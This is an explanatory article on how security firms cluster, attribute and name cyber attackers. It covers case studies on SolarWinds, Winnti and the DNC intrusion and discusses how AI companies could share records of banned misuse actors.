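# Naming attackers in cybersecurity and tracking the misuse of AI across companies

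## Attackers, incidents and the records kept of them

Cyber threat intelligence is knowledge about who attacks computer systems, how they work, what they want and what traces they leave. Analysts produce it by collecting evidence from many attacks and interpreting it for someone who has to make a decision. A suspicious internet address on its own is raw information. Under the terms used in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US standards agency NIST, it becomes intelligence once an analyst has added enough context for someone to act on it.

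A threat actor is a person or group that carries out attacks or other malicious operations, such as a lone fraudster, a ransomware gang or a unit of an intelligence service. A misuse actor is a threat actor that uses an AI model for harmful ends, whether or not it attacks the model itself. For example, someone who uses a chatbot to draft fraudulent e-mails is a misuse actor.

Much threat intelligence comes from security vendors, companies that sell protective software and help customers after a break-in. Their advantage is telemetry, the data they collect from their own products and customers, which others cannot normally see. Secureworks' *Counter Threat Unit Researchers Publish Threat Group Definitions* reports that the firm was monitoring the networks of over 4,000 customers at the time and that its response teams had handled more than 1,000 incidents in 2019.

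Governments also produce threat intelligence, often as short warnings. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Vulnerabilities in Microsoft SharePoint* (2026) told organisations to patch their document-sharing servers at once, because attackers were already using two flaws in them.

AI companies are newer to this work, and their data comes from accounts and conversations rather than infected machines. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and its *Threat Intelligence* page describes a routine that any security vendor would recognise. The company's team detects suspicious activity, investigates what the user was doing, works out who is behind it where the evidence allows, bans the accounts and shares its findings when they seem relevant. Google is both a security vendor and an AI developer, and its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Google's Gemini models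 and of other companies' tools.

### From a malicious file to a named group

In February 2025, staff at European government bodies received e-mails about a reorganisation of their ministry, with a link for details that led to a ZIP archive on a public file-hosting service. Unit 42, the threat intelligence arm of the US security company Palo Alto Networks, believes that an Estonian government body noticed the campaign and uploaded one of the archives to a public malware repository. The archive's Estonian file name referred to structural changes at the Police and Border Guard Board.

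It contained a program with the same name and an empty image file. The program ran only if the machine's screen was wide enough and the image was in the same folder. Security companies often test a suspicious program by running it alone on an isolated machine, where this one would quit. On a victim's computer, it looked for five antivirus products, fetched three files from the code-hosting site GitHub and installed Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that attackers also use to control machines remotely.

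This examination yields indicators, which are concrete traces of an operation, such as IP addresses, file hashes, domains or e-mail addresses. A file hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so two organisations can compare hashes to check whether they hold the same file without sharing it. Unit 42 published its findings a year later, listing 12 IP addresses, 12 domains and 11 hashes. One of the domains, gouvn.me, imitated the "gouv" that French-speaking governments use in their web addresses.

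Indicators are easy to check, but attackers can easily replace them, so analysts also record techniques. A technique is a described way of attacking, usually with a number in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. The people behind the Estonian file sent deceptive e-mails, tried known flaws in unpatched software, and left small scripts on web servers that would let them return later. None of these techniques is rare, so more specific details help an analyst more, such as the exact commands somebody typed or an odd setting in a common tool.

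An activity cluster is a set of observations that an analyst judges to be related, before anyone decides who is behind them. Unit 42 gives an example with three events in the rules it published in 2025. A bank receives a phishing e-mail with a malicious attachment, a different bank reports an infection by a file with the same hash, and then a blog post links that hash to a suspected phishing campaign. These events are enough to form a cluster, provided the analyst records why they look connected by more than coincidence. The analyst doesn't need to know who sent the e-mail or what the attack was meant to achieve.

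Clusters grow, split and merge as evidence comes in. Unit 42's *It's All in the Name* describes analysts who study attacks on American medical facilities, find that two clusters share custom-made malware, and merge them into one group. Under the firm's later rules, its analysts normally watch a cluster for at least six months before attributing it to a single actor, because a shorter period makes it easier to lump unrelated attacks together. The group then gets a temporary label. The senders of the ministry e-mails became TGR-STA-1030, in which TGR means threat group, STA means that the group apparently serves a state, and 1030 is a serial number. By early 2026, Unit 42 had found that the group had broken into at least 70 organisations in 37 countries.

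Attribution is the judgement that a particular group, organisation or state is behind an activity cluster. Here there was a good deal of circumstantial evidence. The operators worked hours that fit the GMT+8 time zone. They scanned Czech government networks in the weeks after the Czech president met the Dalai Lama. When one of their disguised connections failed, they connected directly from addresses belonging to an internet provider in their region. Unit 42 concluded with high confidence that the group was "state-aligned" and operated from Asia, but did not name a country.

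Two anonymous sources told Reuters, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2026), that an earlier Palo Alto Networks draft had tied the hackers to Beijing. They said executives softened the wording because they feared retaliation, weeks after news that China had banned the company's software. Palo Alto Networks denied any connection with the ban. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the sources are anonymous, but the dispute shows that the same cluster of hashes, domains and victims can be attributed to either "a group in Asia" or "a Chinese state group". A researcher at SentinelOne, a competing vendor, publicly placed the activity in a pattern of campaigns linked to China.

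Palo Alto Networks warned the victims and passed its findings to the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies whose members build such material into their own products. Within four days of the report's publication, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, had relayed the news in *Shadow Campaigns* (2026). Johnson and colleagues describe how administrators load the indicators from such reports into their detection systems, while managers use the broader picture to plan their defences. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware and the groups that use it, lists the attackers under a second name, UNC6619.

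### Four things a record can be about

People in this field speak loosely of "tracking threats", and the phrase covers records of quite different things.

An incident database is for events that happened once, to somebody, on a date, such as TGR-STA-1030's break-in at a Mongolian law enforcement body on 15 September 2025. Some incident databases cover only AI, and each record in them describes a single harmful or nearly harmful event involving an AI system.

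A weakness is a flaw that an attacker could use, even if no one has. The same group tried to exploit CVE-2019-11580, a flaw in the login software Atlassian Crowd, on a foreign ministry's server for electronic passports and visas. That identifier comes from CVE, the public catalogue that gives each listed software flaw its own number.

A behaviour is a way of working that different attackers may share, and ATT&CK is the main catalogue of behaviours. *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression*, published by the standards body OASIS, uses an invented attacker, "Adversary Bravo", to illustrate the organisation's format for exchanging threat intelligence. Bravo's malware makes Windows run it at every login. ATT&CK lists this behaviour as technique T1547.001, regardless of which attacker uses it.

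An actor is whoever carried out an attack, and a catalogue of actors is called an actor list. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) describes a typical entry as a name, aliases (other names said to refer to the same actor), a country, reports about the group and the behaviours in those reports. MITRE's ATT&CK can confuse newcomers because it lists actors as well as techniques. Its entry G0007, for example, is APT28, a group that ATT&CK's editors link to Russian military intelligence. Each entry in an actor list is somebody's judgement about which observations belong together. MITRE defines its groups as clusters of activity that the security community tracks under a common name, and warns that the other names on a group's page may only partly overlap with it.

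One vendor report can contain several of these. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) gives four CVE numbers, a step-by-step account of the attackers' behaviour, a long table of indicators and three actors. Microsoft identified two as established Chinese state groups. It tracked the third under a provisional label, Storm-2603, and judged with moderate confidence that this group was based in China. All three were targeting the same flaws in the same month. A company that found signs of those exploits on its server would know what to patch, but it could not determine from the CVE numbers which of the three had been there, or whether it was someone else.

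### The banned user

The same gap appears when the attacker is a customer of an AI company. In an invented example, a company called Alder notices a user who asks its model to write e-mails in the name of a payroll department and to repair a program that steals passwords. Alder's investigators read the conversations, conclude that this is fraud and close the account. Their internal file, A-31, contains the user's e-mail address, payment details, IP addresses and the broken program. Months later, Alder publishes a paragraph about a "financially motivated actor" who targeted payroll staff.

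The day after the ban, the user opens an account at a second company, Birch, with a new e-mail address and payment card, and asks for help with the same program. Birch has no reason to suspect the user, and its own detection tools take several weeks to flag the account. Its investigators, with no earlier findings to work from, reach much the same conclusion as Alder's did. They ban the user and file the case under their own name for it, Paper Heron.

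Neither record helps Birch. Alder's internal file might have helped because it contains the program itself, but nobody at Birch can see it. Birch's staff can read the published paragraph, but it fits thousands of fraudsters. The public catalogues don't help much either. The user exploited no software flaw, so there is no CVE number to look up, and an ATT&CK number for phishing would match half the cases in Birch's files. The code A-31 would identify a single actor, but only to people who work at Alder.

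Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses internal designators for actors who abuse AI, and the company hopes its case studies will help other developers recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. A similar pattern is weaker than a match, though, so before Birch could say that it had found A-31, it would have to decide whether it was claiming to have found the same actor or only similar behaviour.

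### What "the same actor" could mean

The strongest claim is that the same person used both accounts. Birch would need this claim to justify closing the new account based on Alder's ban alone, before the user had done anything wrong at Birch.

The two accounts could also belong to the same team. Perhaps Alder banned one member of a gang and another member opened the account at Birch, using the same victim list and half-working program. In that case, no individual has evaded a ban, but both accounts serve one operation, and an investigator would want to read the two files together.

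Sharing an employer is a looser connection. Secureworks separates "threat groups", clusters of activity seen in cyberspace, from "threat actors", the people and organisations with real-world locations. The two need not correspond one to one. An intelligence service may run several teams that look nothing alike from outside, and a subcontractor may take on a new contract. People can even work for an operation without knowing it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's local researchers appeared to have no idea who was behind it. If one of those researchers had a personal chatbot account, a list of accounts belonging to everyone who worked for the operation would include it alongside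 those of the people who planned it.

Shared tools are the weakest evidence that two incidents have the same attacker. Analysts once grouped the intrusions that used a remote-control program called Winnti under a single "Winnti Group". *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025) recounts how several threat actors were later found to have been using the program. Alder's user and Birch's user might likewise be strangers who bought the same password stealer from the same seller.

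Which of these matters depends on the job. *Uncovering ICS Threat Groups*, from Dragos, a firm that specialises in industrial systems, says that analysts group activity to answer different questions: which attacks come from the same operators, which malware might have the same author, and which operations show the same capabilities. Birch could build a filter for the password stealer regardless of who uses it, but identity matters when it bans a customer. If Alder marks two accounts as "the same actor" because they used the same program, and Birch takes this to mean the same person, Birch may ban someone whom Alder has never dealt with.

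## How security firms name attackers and why the names differ

Security vendors often have to warn customers about an attack before they know who is behind it, so many give the attacker a temporary label and replace it once they know more. Mandiant, an American security firm now owned by Google, has publicly explained how it does this. In one of its best-known cases, the process took about a year and a half.

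### From a temporary label to a formal name

When Mandiant's analysts find related traces that they can't connect to a known group, they give the cluster an UNC number, short for "uncategorised". Until July 2026, they could rename the cluster as they learned more. Infosecurity Europe's *What's in a Name?* explains that a cluster got a TEMP name, such as TEMP.Periscope, once analysts had traced it to a coherent group but were not yet confident about its motives. A group with a confirmed state sponsor received an APT number, for "advanced persistent threat", and a financially motivated group received a FIN number.

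Collier and Ronis (2023), in *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution*, divide the work behind Mandiant's labels into three tiers. Analysts first link indicators into a cluster. They then profile how the attackers behave and what they can do, which helps defenders anticipate them. Finally, they identify the people or their sponsor, which takes far more staff, data and time. Many organisations never need this last tier; a small company, for example, can block malicious addresses without knowing which government paid for them.

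A cluster can also turn out to belong to a group that already has a name. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* describes how the company grades these links. "Confirmed" means full confidence. "Suspected" means moderate or high confidence, for example when several good pieces of evidence overlap. "Possible Association" means low confidence, and it may rest on a single overlap or on techniques that many attackers use. A customer who looks up APT41 can view only confirmed activity or include the weaker links, so the group looks larger or smaller depending on the setting.

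UNC2452 went through this process in public. On 13 December 2020, FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, reported that someone had hidden malware in updates to Orion, a business program from SolarWinds. Organisations around the world had installed the updates. FireEye called the intruder UNC2452, and other names quickly appeared. The security firm Volexity used the name "Dark Halo" and said it was the same actor, though FireEye had not confirmed this. A Washington Post reporter cited unnamed officials who blamed APT29, a Russian group that Mandiant had tracked since at least 2014. Recorded Future (2020), another threat intelligence firm, called the attribution "messy".

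In April 2021, the US and British governments attributed the SolarWinds attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and mentioned APT29 in their statements, but Mandiant still kept UNC2452 separate from APT29. That December, Mandiant researchers described two more clusters, UNC3004 and UNC2652. According to O'Donnell-Welch, they found it "plausible" that both were the same group as UNC2452, but did not have enough evidence to say so with high confidence. Mandiant merged UNC2652 into APT29 in April 2022 and had merged UNC2452 by May. Security Solutions Media's *UNC2452 attacks traced back to Russian espionage group* (2022) reports that the UNC2452 merger followed an extensive comparison using Mandiant's first-hand data. An update at the top of FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) now identifies UNC2452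 as APT29.

The old label remains after a merger. Roa and colleagues point out that it may be the only thing that connects the original report and its indicators with later work on the group. Their example is a Chinese espionage group for which Mandiant has used the connected names UNC2630, TEMP.Bottle and APT5.

### What a reader can learn from a name

The main naming systems differ in how much information they put into the name itself. APT29 has a name in each of them.

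| Naming system | Name for APT29 | What a reader can tell from the name |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, until July 2026 | APT29 | A state backs the group, but not which state |
| CrowdStrike | Cozy Bear | Russia |
| Microsoft, since 2023 | Midnight Blizzard | Russia |
| Secureworks | IRON RITUAL, IRON HEMLOCK | Russia |
| MITRE | G0016 | Nothing |
| Google, since July 2026 | ICE RELIC | Russia |

CrowdStrike, a large American vendor, includes an animal in each group's name. If the group works for a state, the animal shows which one. Pandas are Chinese, Bears are Russian and Kittens are Iranian. Otherwise, the animal shows the group's motive. Spiders are criminals and Jackals are politically motivated hackers, so these names don't show where a group is based.

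Microsoft used to name attackers after chemical elements, which didn't indicate an attacker's country or motive. In 2023 it switched to weather terms, such as Blizzard for Russia and Sandstorm for Iran, so the Iranian group Phosphorus became Mint Sandstorm. Sherrod DeGrippo, who directs threat intelligence strategy at Microsoft, told TechTarget in *Vendors: Threat actor taxonomies are confusing but essential* that the change would make specific actors easier for customers to recognise. Customers also had to update their own databases to match the new names.

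Trend Micro, a Japanese vendor, forbids its analysts to attribute an attack to any particular state, and its names refer only to motives: Earth for espionage, Water for money, Fire for destruction, Wind for activism, and Void where the motive is mixed or unconfirmed. Unit 42 names groups after constellations, which can indicate a country, a motive or a method: Taurus means China, Libra means the group wants money, and Scorpius means it uses ransomware.

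MITRE's G-numbers contain no information about the attacker, but the record filed under each number does. The numbers are also not permanent. MITRE once assigned G0118 to UNC2452 but later withdrew the number, according to Glexia, a security company that republishes MITRE's data. MITRE's *APT29* (2017) now lists UNC2452 as one of fourteen names associated with G0016.

A formal name also doesn't show how confident the analysts are. Collier and Ronis point out that a team may be very confident that Russia was behind an operation but much less confident about which Russian group carried it out. "Bear" stands for Russia, but an analyst who writes "Cozy Bear" is naming both the country and the group.

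### Google's change of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, Google announced that it would replace the APT and FIN numbers with two-word names. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) explains that the second word is a category: CASTLE for China, ION for Iran, NEPTUNE for North Korea, RELIC for Russia and COMET for cybercrime. Where possible, the first word comes from a name already in public use, so APT44, which many people call Sandworm, became SANDWORM RELIC. If no such name exists, Google generates a word at random to avoid bias, and its analysts check it. FIN7 is now WILD COMET, and APT5, which already had three names, is now also called BASALT CASTLE.

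Google gave two main reasons. Mandiant and Google's older Threat Analysis Group had built separate catalogues, so Google had two names, APT29 and ICECAP, for the group it now calls ICE RELIC. Google also argued that numbers don't give defenders the context they need to act quickly, and that tracking attackers shouldn't depend on memorisation. In 2023, by contrast, Jamie Collier of Mandiant defended the firm's "sober, or even dull" names in Infosecurity Magazine's *Do We Need A 'Rosetta Stone' of Cyber Attribution?*, saying that they didn't glamorise attackers.

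Google kept its naming system simple partly so that others could match its names to their own. But it cautioned that direct comparisons between one firm's actors and another's are "rarely possible", because no two organisations see exactly the same threats. Even if ICE RELIC and Midnight Blizzard refer to the same Russian hackers, Google and Microsoft may disagree about which attacks those hackers carried out.

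Google is making the change gradually. It began with several dozen of the most active groups, kept the old names searchable and still uses UNC numbers for new clusters. In August 2026, it published *Distinct Clusters Target Individuals of Interest to Russia*, about hackers trying to take over people's online accounts. According to SecurityBrief UK, Google was highly confident that all three clusters in the report had a Russian connection, but only moderately confident that two of them, UNC6293 and UNC7005, belonged to a part of ICE RELIC. All three kept their UNC numbers. SecurityBrief UK described ICE RELIC as "better known as APT29". In November, *Russian cyber-espionage group used stolen cloud data to hack into organizations* (Antoniuk, 2026) still used both the new and old names for another Russian group, "Cold Relic or ColdRiver".

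### Why the names differ

Vendors most often attribute the different names to differences in their telemetry. Feike Hacquebord of Trend Micro told Infosecurity Magazine that firms may be working on the same problem with different pieces of evidence. In early 2022, for example, attackers used WhisperGate, malware that destroys data, against Ukrainian organisations. CrowdStrike attributed the attack to a group it called Ember Bear, Mandiant attributed it to UNC2589, and Google's Threat Analysis Group later called UNC2589 "Frozenvista". All three teams saw strong links to Russian intelligence, but those links did not establish that Ember Bear and UNC2589 were the same group.

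A firm usually can't fill such gaps afterwards. Roa and colleagues note that an attack happens on particular machines at a particular time, and a vendor with no sensors there cannot check a competitor's findings later. A firm with few customers can also misjudge how widespread an attack is. BushidoToken, in *Threat Group Naming Schemes In Cyber Threat Intelligence*, warns that a few intrusions may look highly targeted to a small vendor, while a company with as much data as Microsoft would see that they are part of much more widespread activity.

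Two firms with identical evidence could still define different groups, because they set different thresholds for merging clusters. A higher threshold produces more, smaller groups. MITRE notes that some researchers put all North Korean state hacking under one name, Lazarus Group, while others divide it into several groups. Unit 42 gives each piece of evidence default scores for reliability and credibility. Trend Micro also scores evidence, and it has a temporary stage between clustering and naming. Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework* presents this stage as protection against unstable names and labels driven by hype.

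MITRE's list of names for APT29 includes two that follow Secureworks' pattern, IRON RITUAL and IRON HEMLOCK, and two that follow Microsoft's old one, NOBELIUM and YTTRIUM. This suggests that each firm at some point tracked two separate groups that MITRE now treats as one.

Attackers add to the confusion by sharing tools and changing teams. Mandiant suspected with high confidence that the North Korean cluster UNC2970 was UNC577, also known as TEMP.Hermit, but it also believed that UNC577 shared code and complete malware tools with other North Korean groups. In a ransomware attack, one group may write the malware and another may break into the victim's network, so one vendor could name the developers and another the intruders, and both would be right.

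These disagreements persist because security firms keep evidence secret. Before publishing, a vendor has to consider its sources, the victim's reaction, the political situation and what the attackers might do once they know someone is watching them. In many countries, national security law also restricts what firms may share. Outsiders can read that Mandiant merged UNC2452 into APT29, but they can't repeat the comparison behind that decision, so a competitor has to trust Mandiant or keep its own name.

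Names also have marketing value. Chris Morgan, an analyst at the security firm ReliaQuest, told Infosecurity Magazine that each team wants a competitive edge and doesn't want to "piggyback" on other companies' names. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems, who maintains a public spreadsheet of group names, admits that analysts secretly love names like Wicked Panda because they make tedious work feel heroic.

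BushidoToken rejects the idea that firms invent names only for marketing, but complains in the same article that smaller vendors borrow CrowdStrike's credibility by copying its animal names, as the Israeli firm Check Point did with "Twisted Panda". This suggests that the names have some commercial value. It is hard to say how much marketing adds to the confusion. Roa and colleagues found that the groups with the most aliases are also those that the most vendors write about, but this would be true whether the vendors wanted publicity or had different evidence.

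### How a piece of malware became a group

Security firms sometimes share a name without agreeing on what it means, as they did with Winnti, a remote-control program that several attackers turned out to be using. In *What even is Winnti?*, Gordon traces the confusion from 2013 to 2020.

The antivirus company Symantec had named a family of malware Winnti, and in 2013 its Russian competitor Kaspersky used the same name for a group of attackers. Kaspersky had studied intrusions at video game companies going back to 2010, in which the attackers stole source code, created in-game currency to sell, and took code-signing certificates. Software companies use these certificates to prove that a program is theirs, so malware signed with a stolen one looks legitimate. The group also targeted particular ethnic groups, which pointed to a Chinese state sponsor, and its members carelessly left Chinese-speaking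 online personas exposed.

About a year later, FireEye reported that several Chinese groups appeared to be sharing malware developers, certificates and infrastructure. The report, which covered some of the stolen certificates Kaspersky had written about, was an early warning that this evidence might not single out one group. Even so, by mid-2015 Kaspersky had connected the Winnti malware to research on another suspected Chinese group, Axiom. In 2016, the security firm Cylance tied a further set of attacks to Winnti because of stolen certificates.

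Other firms tried to name the malware and the attackers separately. In 2016, Symantec began to call one set of attackers Blackfly and kept "Winnti" for the malware, but the distinction didn't catch on. Microsoft divided the malware's users into two groups, BARIUM and LEAD. BARIUM went after gaming, multimedia and internet companies, and often befriended its targets on social media before sending them a malicious file. LEAD stole industrial secrets from manufacturers, drug companies and universities. It tended to either e-mail the Winnti installer directly or guess a server's password and copy the malware onto it.

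In April 2017, Trend Micro again treated Winnti as a single group, describing it as criminals who had made fake antivirus software in 2007 and turned to game companies in 2009. Trend Micro's evidence was a profile that somebody had used to register several of the domains that controlled the malware. The profile may well have identified a real person, but not everyone who used the malware necessarily shared that person's history. Three months later, the security firm ProtectWise published two posts on the "Winnti group", and afterwards had to update them to say that it meant the group Microsoft called LEAD.

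In 2019, the Slovak vendor ESET concluded that Axiom and Winnti were the same group. MITRE considers them distinct because reports about them describe different techniques and targets. Also in 2019, FireEye created the name APT41 for a subset of the Winnti activity. FireEye described APT41 as a group that spied for the Chinese state and also stole for profit, and speculated from the group's working hours that its members were contractors with a second job. APT41 shared malware with seven other suspected Chinese groups.

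By 2020, Gordon could link "Winnti" to at least fifteen other names, some of which probably belonged to separate groups. The name no longer identified particular targets, tools or techniques, and it was unclear whether it referred to one set of people. MITRE now gives the Winnti malware its own record, and *Winnti for Windows* (2017) notes that several groups have probably used it, including one still called Winnti Group.

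Gordon recommends that researchers contact whoever coined a name before they use it. If their cluster differs from the original, they should choose a new name and explain how the two clusters differ.

### Do separate names record separate evidence?

Vendors give similar reasons for keeping their own names. Kyle Wilhoit of Unit 42 told TechTarget that every company has its own view of an actor's activity and needs its own name for what it sees. Shanyn Ronis of Mandiant says that a firm with its own names can merge groups, split them or disagree with competitors, and that putting different things into one category leads to mistakes over time.

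The Winnti case supports this argument. Firms caused confusion by putting new evidence under an old name, and Microsoft's two new names reduced it. ProtectWise could correct its posts because LEAD, one of Microsoft's names, had a narrower definition than Winnti.

The SolarWinds case is more mixed. A temporary name let FireEye publish immediately without guessing, and it would have spared the firm a retraction if the officials who blamed APT29 had been wrong. But Mandiant reached the same conclusion as those officials about a year after two governments had publicly named the SVR. Until then, defenders who relied on Mandiant had no confirmation that what they knew about APT29 applied to the SolarWinds intruder. Collier and Ronis accept that if firms set the bar for merging clusters too high, customers will struggle to deal with important threats in time.

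If names differ mainly because firms can't see each other's data, they should converge when teams with separate evidence join the same company. At Google this happened, but slowly. Two such teams already belonged to Google in 2023 but still had different names for the WhisperGate attackers, and the common system only arrived in July 2026. Separate evidence may explain why two sets of names arise, but habit and the effort of combining them can keep both in use for years.

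The argument also doesn't explain why firms rename groups they already know. Microsoft changed Phosphorus to Mint Sandstorm, and Google changed APT29 to ICE RELIC, to make the names easier to understand, not to reflect new findings about the hackers. That is a reasonable aim, and Morgan says he remembers famous software flaws by their names rather than their CVE numbers. But each change gave defenders another alias to learn, even though the evidence was the same.

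A plain label such as UNC2452 is enough if the purpose is only to keep evidence separate, but outsiders need to know how one firm's cluster relates to another's. Roth, who likes colourful names, insists that vendors should point out where their indicators and techniques overlap with earlier reports. Otherwise, he argues, matching the names becomes an "irresolvable task".

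## What inconsistent names cost defenders

In Dark Reading's *Firms Far From Taming The Tower Of APT Babel* (2013), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike complained that the industry had "no common lexicon" for targeted attacks, which made it harder for firms to share what they knew. CrowdStrike called one Chinese espionage group Comment Panda, Mandiant called it APT1, and Secureworks put it in a broader category called the Shanghai Group. Neither Meyers nor the other analysts in the article quantified the harm.

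Evidence since then comes from interviews with practitioners, a comparison of two vendors' data and sworn testimony about one break-in. People often lump together two costs. A naming cost is the extra work and missed connections that result when people hold records of the same attacker under different names. A visibility cost is the harm from not having a record, either because nobody collected it or because whoever did kept it private. Alder and Birch, the two invented AI companies, mainly face a visibility cost, because Birch couldn't have read Alder's file even if both had called the banned user Paper Heron.

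### From two reports to one set of detection rules

Suppose a hospital's analyst finds a suspicious file, and a CrowdStrike report links its hash to Cozy Bear. The analyst wants to know what else this group does, to look for other traces of it on the hospital's network. A search for "Cozy Bear" may miss reports that only mention Midnight Blizzard, ICE RELIC or UNC2452, so the analyst first has to find the group's other names.

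The next step is to decide whether two reports describe the same attackers. *Threat actor naming*, a set of guidelines from the threat-sharing project MISP, attributes the difficulty partly to the lack of a common register and to vendors, who often don't explain what they based a name on or when they began to use it. One analyst interviewed by Saha, Mattei and colleagues for *Expert Insights into Advanced Persistent Threats* matches reports by hand, noting the attacker, its capabilities, its infrastructure and its victims for each report and then looking for overlaps.

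If the reports describe the same group, the analyst can merge their lists of indicators and techniques. Wrongly matching reports on different groups would lead the hospital to search for the techniques of a group that never broke in, while missing a true match would leave it searching for only some of the intruder's traces.

Finally, the analyst updates the hospital's detection rules, which determine when its monitoring software raises an alarm, and searches old logs for the traces they have just learned about. Names matter much less at this point, because a rule that blocks a malicious address works the same way whatever the analyst calls the attacker.

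Some of this work has to be repeated. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that lists of aliases go out of date as groups change and researchers revise their judgements. When Mandiant merged UNC2452 into APT29, for example, anyone who had kept separate files on the two had a reason to reopen them. Forrester's *Decoding The Naming Game* describes security teams that build their own translation tables, and calls the result "operational drag". Welland's *Decoding the Name Game* (2023) observes a growing tendency to put groups under a single set of names, often from a well-known framework. A team can then file everything in one place, but somebody still has to translate the names in each new report.

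### What practitioners say about names

Saha and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners between November 2023 and April 2024. All had more than five years' experience, and they worked for security firms, government bodies, research groups and companies' own security teams. From their accounts, the researchers identified three levels of attribution:

- **APT classification:** is this a targeted attack by a capable group, or a generic one that thousands of others have also received?
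- **TTP attribution:** which tactics, techniques and procedures is the attacker using, and what known pattern do they fit?
- **Country attribution:** which country or other entity is responsible?

Thirteen of the 15 participants said that different names for the same attacker added to the confusion. One blamed publishers who don't check what others have written. Saha and colleagues infer that inconsistent labels delay responses, but they didn't measure response times. They also warn against generalising from how many participants gave a particular answer. Nine participants described manually reading everything published about an attacker, partly because of the different names. The information also comes in different formats, and software that extracts it makes mistakes, such as flagging google.com as malicious because a report mentions it.

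Practitioners generally cared more about what an attacker was likely to do than about who the attacker was. Seven said a victim's first concern is the extent of the break-in. One said that identifying the country or group responsible comes "right at the end, if at all", because clients mainly want to know that the intruders have gone.

Knowing who an attacker is can still be a quick way to learn how they are likely to behave. Eight participants said some degree of attribution helped guide a response. One explained that linking a malicious program to a known actor gives investigators other indicators and techniques to look for. Another imagined defending a Ukrainian network against Russian and Chinese attackers at the same time. This analyst would stop the Russians first, because they would probably try to wipe the network, while the Chinese attackers would probably stay quietly inside it.

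The interviews also suggest that a good deal of sharing doesn't depend on actor names. Seven participants exchanged sensitive findings in private groups of people they trusted. The organiser of one such group of about 150 analysts described members asking each other daily whether anyone had seen a certain piece of malware or attacks on a certain CVE, and a hash or a CVE number is enough to ask those questions.

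Secrecy was a separate obstacle. One participant said governments don't tell each other about the attacks they suffer. Another said the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Food and Drug Administration keep separate databases of threat events and could be tracking the same actor without realising it. A common name would help there only if somebody could search both databases.

### The same attackers in two vendors' data

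*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared data from two leading vendors, which vendors rarely let outsiders do. One of the researchers worked as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both. Subscriptions in this part of the market cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The team analysed 7,308 reports from 2013 to 2018 and the 420,173 IP addresses, domains and file hashes that came with them.

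The vendors used different names for the same actors, so the researchers translated them with Florian Roth's public spreadsheet. About 60% of the indicators came with an actor's name, but the researchers could match only about 30% of all indicators to an actor in the spreadsheet. This is one of the few published figures that bear directly on naming, though it doesn't show how much of the loss came from inconsistent names and how much from actors that Roth hadn't listed.

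The comparison covered 22 actors that both vendors claimed to track. On average, only 2.8% of the IP addresses, 4.0% of the domains and 2.5% of the file hashes that at least one vendor linked to an actor appeared in both vendors' data. The highest overlap for any actor was 21%, for IP addresses.

These numbers may understate the vendors' overlap. Attackers can alter a file slightly for each victim, which changes its hash, so two vendors may know the same malware without having any hashes in common. The spreadsheet may also have equated names that covered different groups. But the vendors' data overlapped little even when the researchers ignored actor names. Over five months of 2018, 13% of the first vendor's indicators also appeared in the second's much larger collection, and 1.3% of the second's appeared in the first's. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it on average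 more than a month after the other, although this average is based on only 44 cases.

A shared name would therefore change little for a customer of one vendor. The customer would learn that the other vendor also had a file on the attacker, but would still have to buy it or find someone willing to share it. A customer of both vendors would gain more. Software can link two files that have many indicators in common even if the vendors use different names, but when the overlap is 4%, a shared name may be the only way to link them.

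A shared name also wouldn't make the vendors' information correct. A bank told Bouwman and colleagues that it had asked four vendors about an advanced attacker it was facing. One had no information, and the other three each offered a theory. The bank's own observations showed that one theory was "totally wrong". The bank repeated the test a few times and then chose the two vendors that had been right.

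Sharing data can help defenders see more threats, even without naming attackers. *Helping hands*, by Bouwman and Le Pochat, studied a community that compiled a blocklist of malicious domains during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing abuse detection systems had already detected 58.4% of all the domains when the community listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19.

### The Dukes and the Democratic National Committee

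In September 2015, an FBI agent telephoned the US Democratic National Committee (DNC) about suspicious traffic from its network and reached Yared Tamene, its IT director. The agent described a pattern in web addresses to look for and called the suspected intruders "the Dukes", but gave no times or IP addresses. The call was the first of several warnings. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, the FBI approached DNC staff numerous times in 2015 and 2016.

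Tamene's team then looked for information on the Dukes and found one article, which Tamene remembered as coming from Palo Alto Networks. They checked their systems for the traces it listed and found none. Tamene gave this account under oath in 2017, in the House Intelligence Committee's *Interview of Yared Tamene Wolde-Yohannes*. Defense One's *FBI Got Everything It Asked for in DNC Investigation* (2020) reported that the committee released the transcript in May 2020.

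The Dukes were APT29, the group CrowdStrike calls Cozy Bear, but Tamene didn't make the connection at the time. He testified that this "might have hindered" his team's efforts to work out what to look for. The team hadn't completed the first step of the hospital analyst's work, which is to find the group's other names.

They had other problems too. In February 2016, the agent gave Tamene strips of paper with the times of some suspicious traffic, but the FBI had blacked out the addresses. The team searched its logs from November to January and again found nothing. They had also begun to suspect that their firewall wasn't recording the right traffic, and its replacement didn't go online until March.

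On 28 April, the team finally noticed an intruder, but it was APT28, a different Russian group from the one the FBI had warned about. The DNC then hired CrowdStrike, whose tools revealed the extent of the break-in within a few days and showed that APT29 was also in the network.

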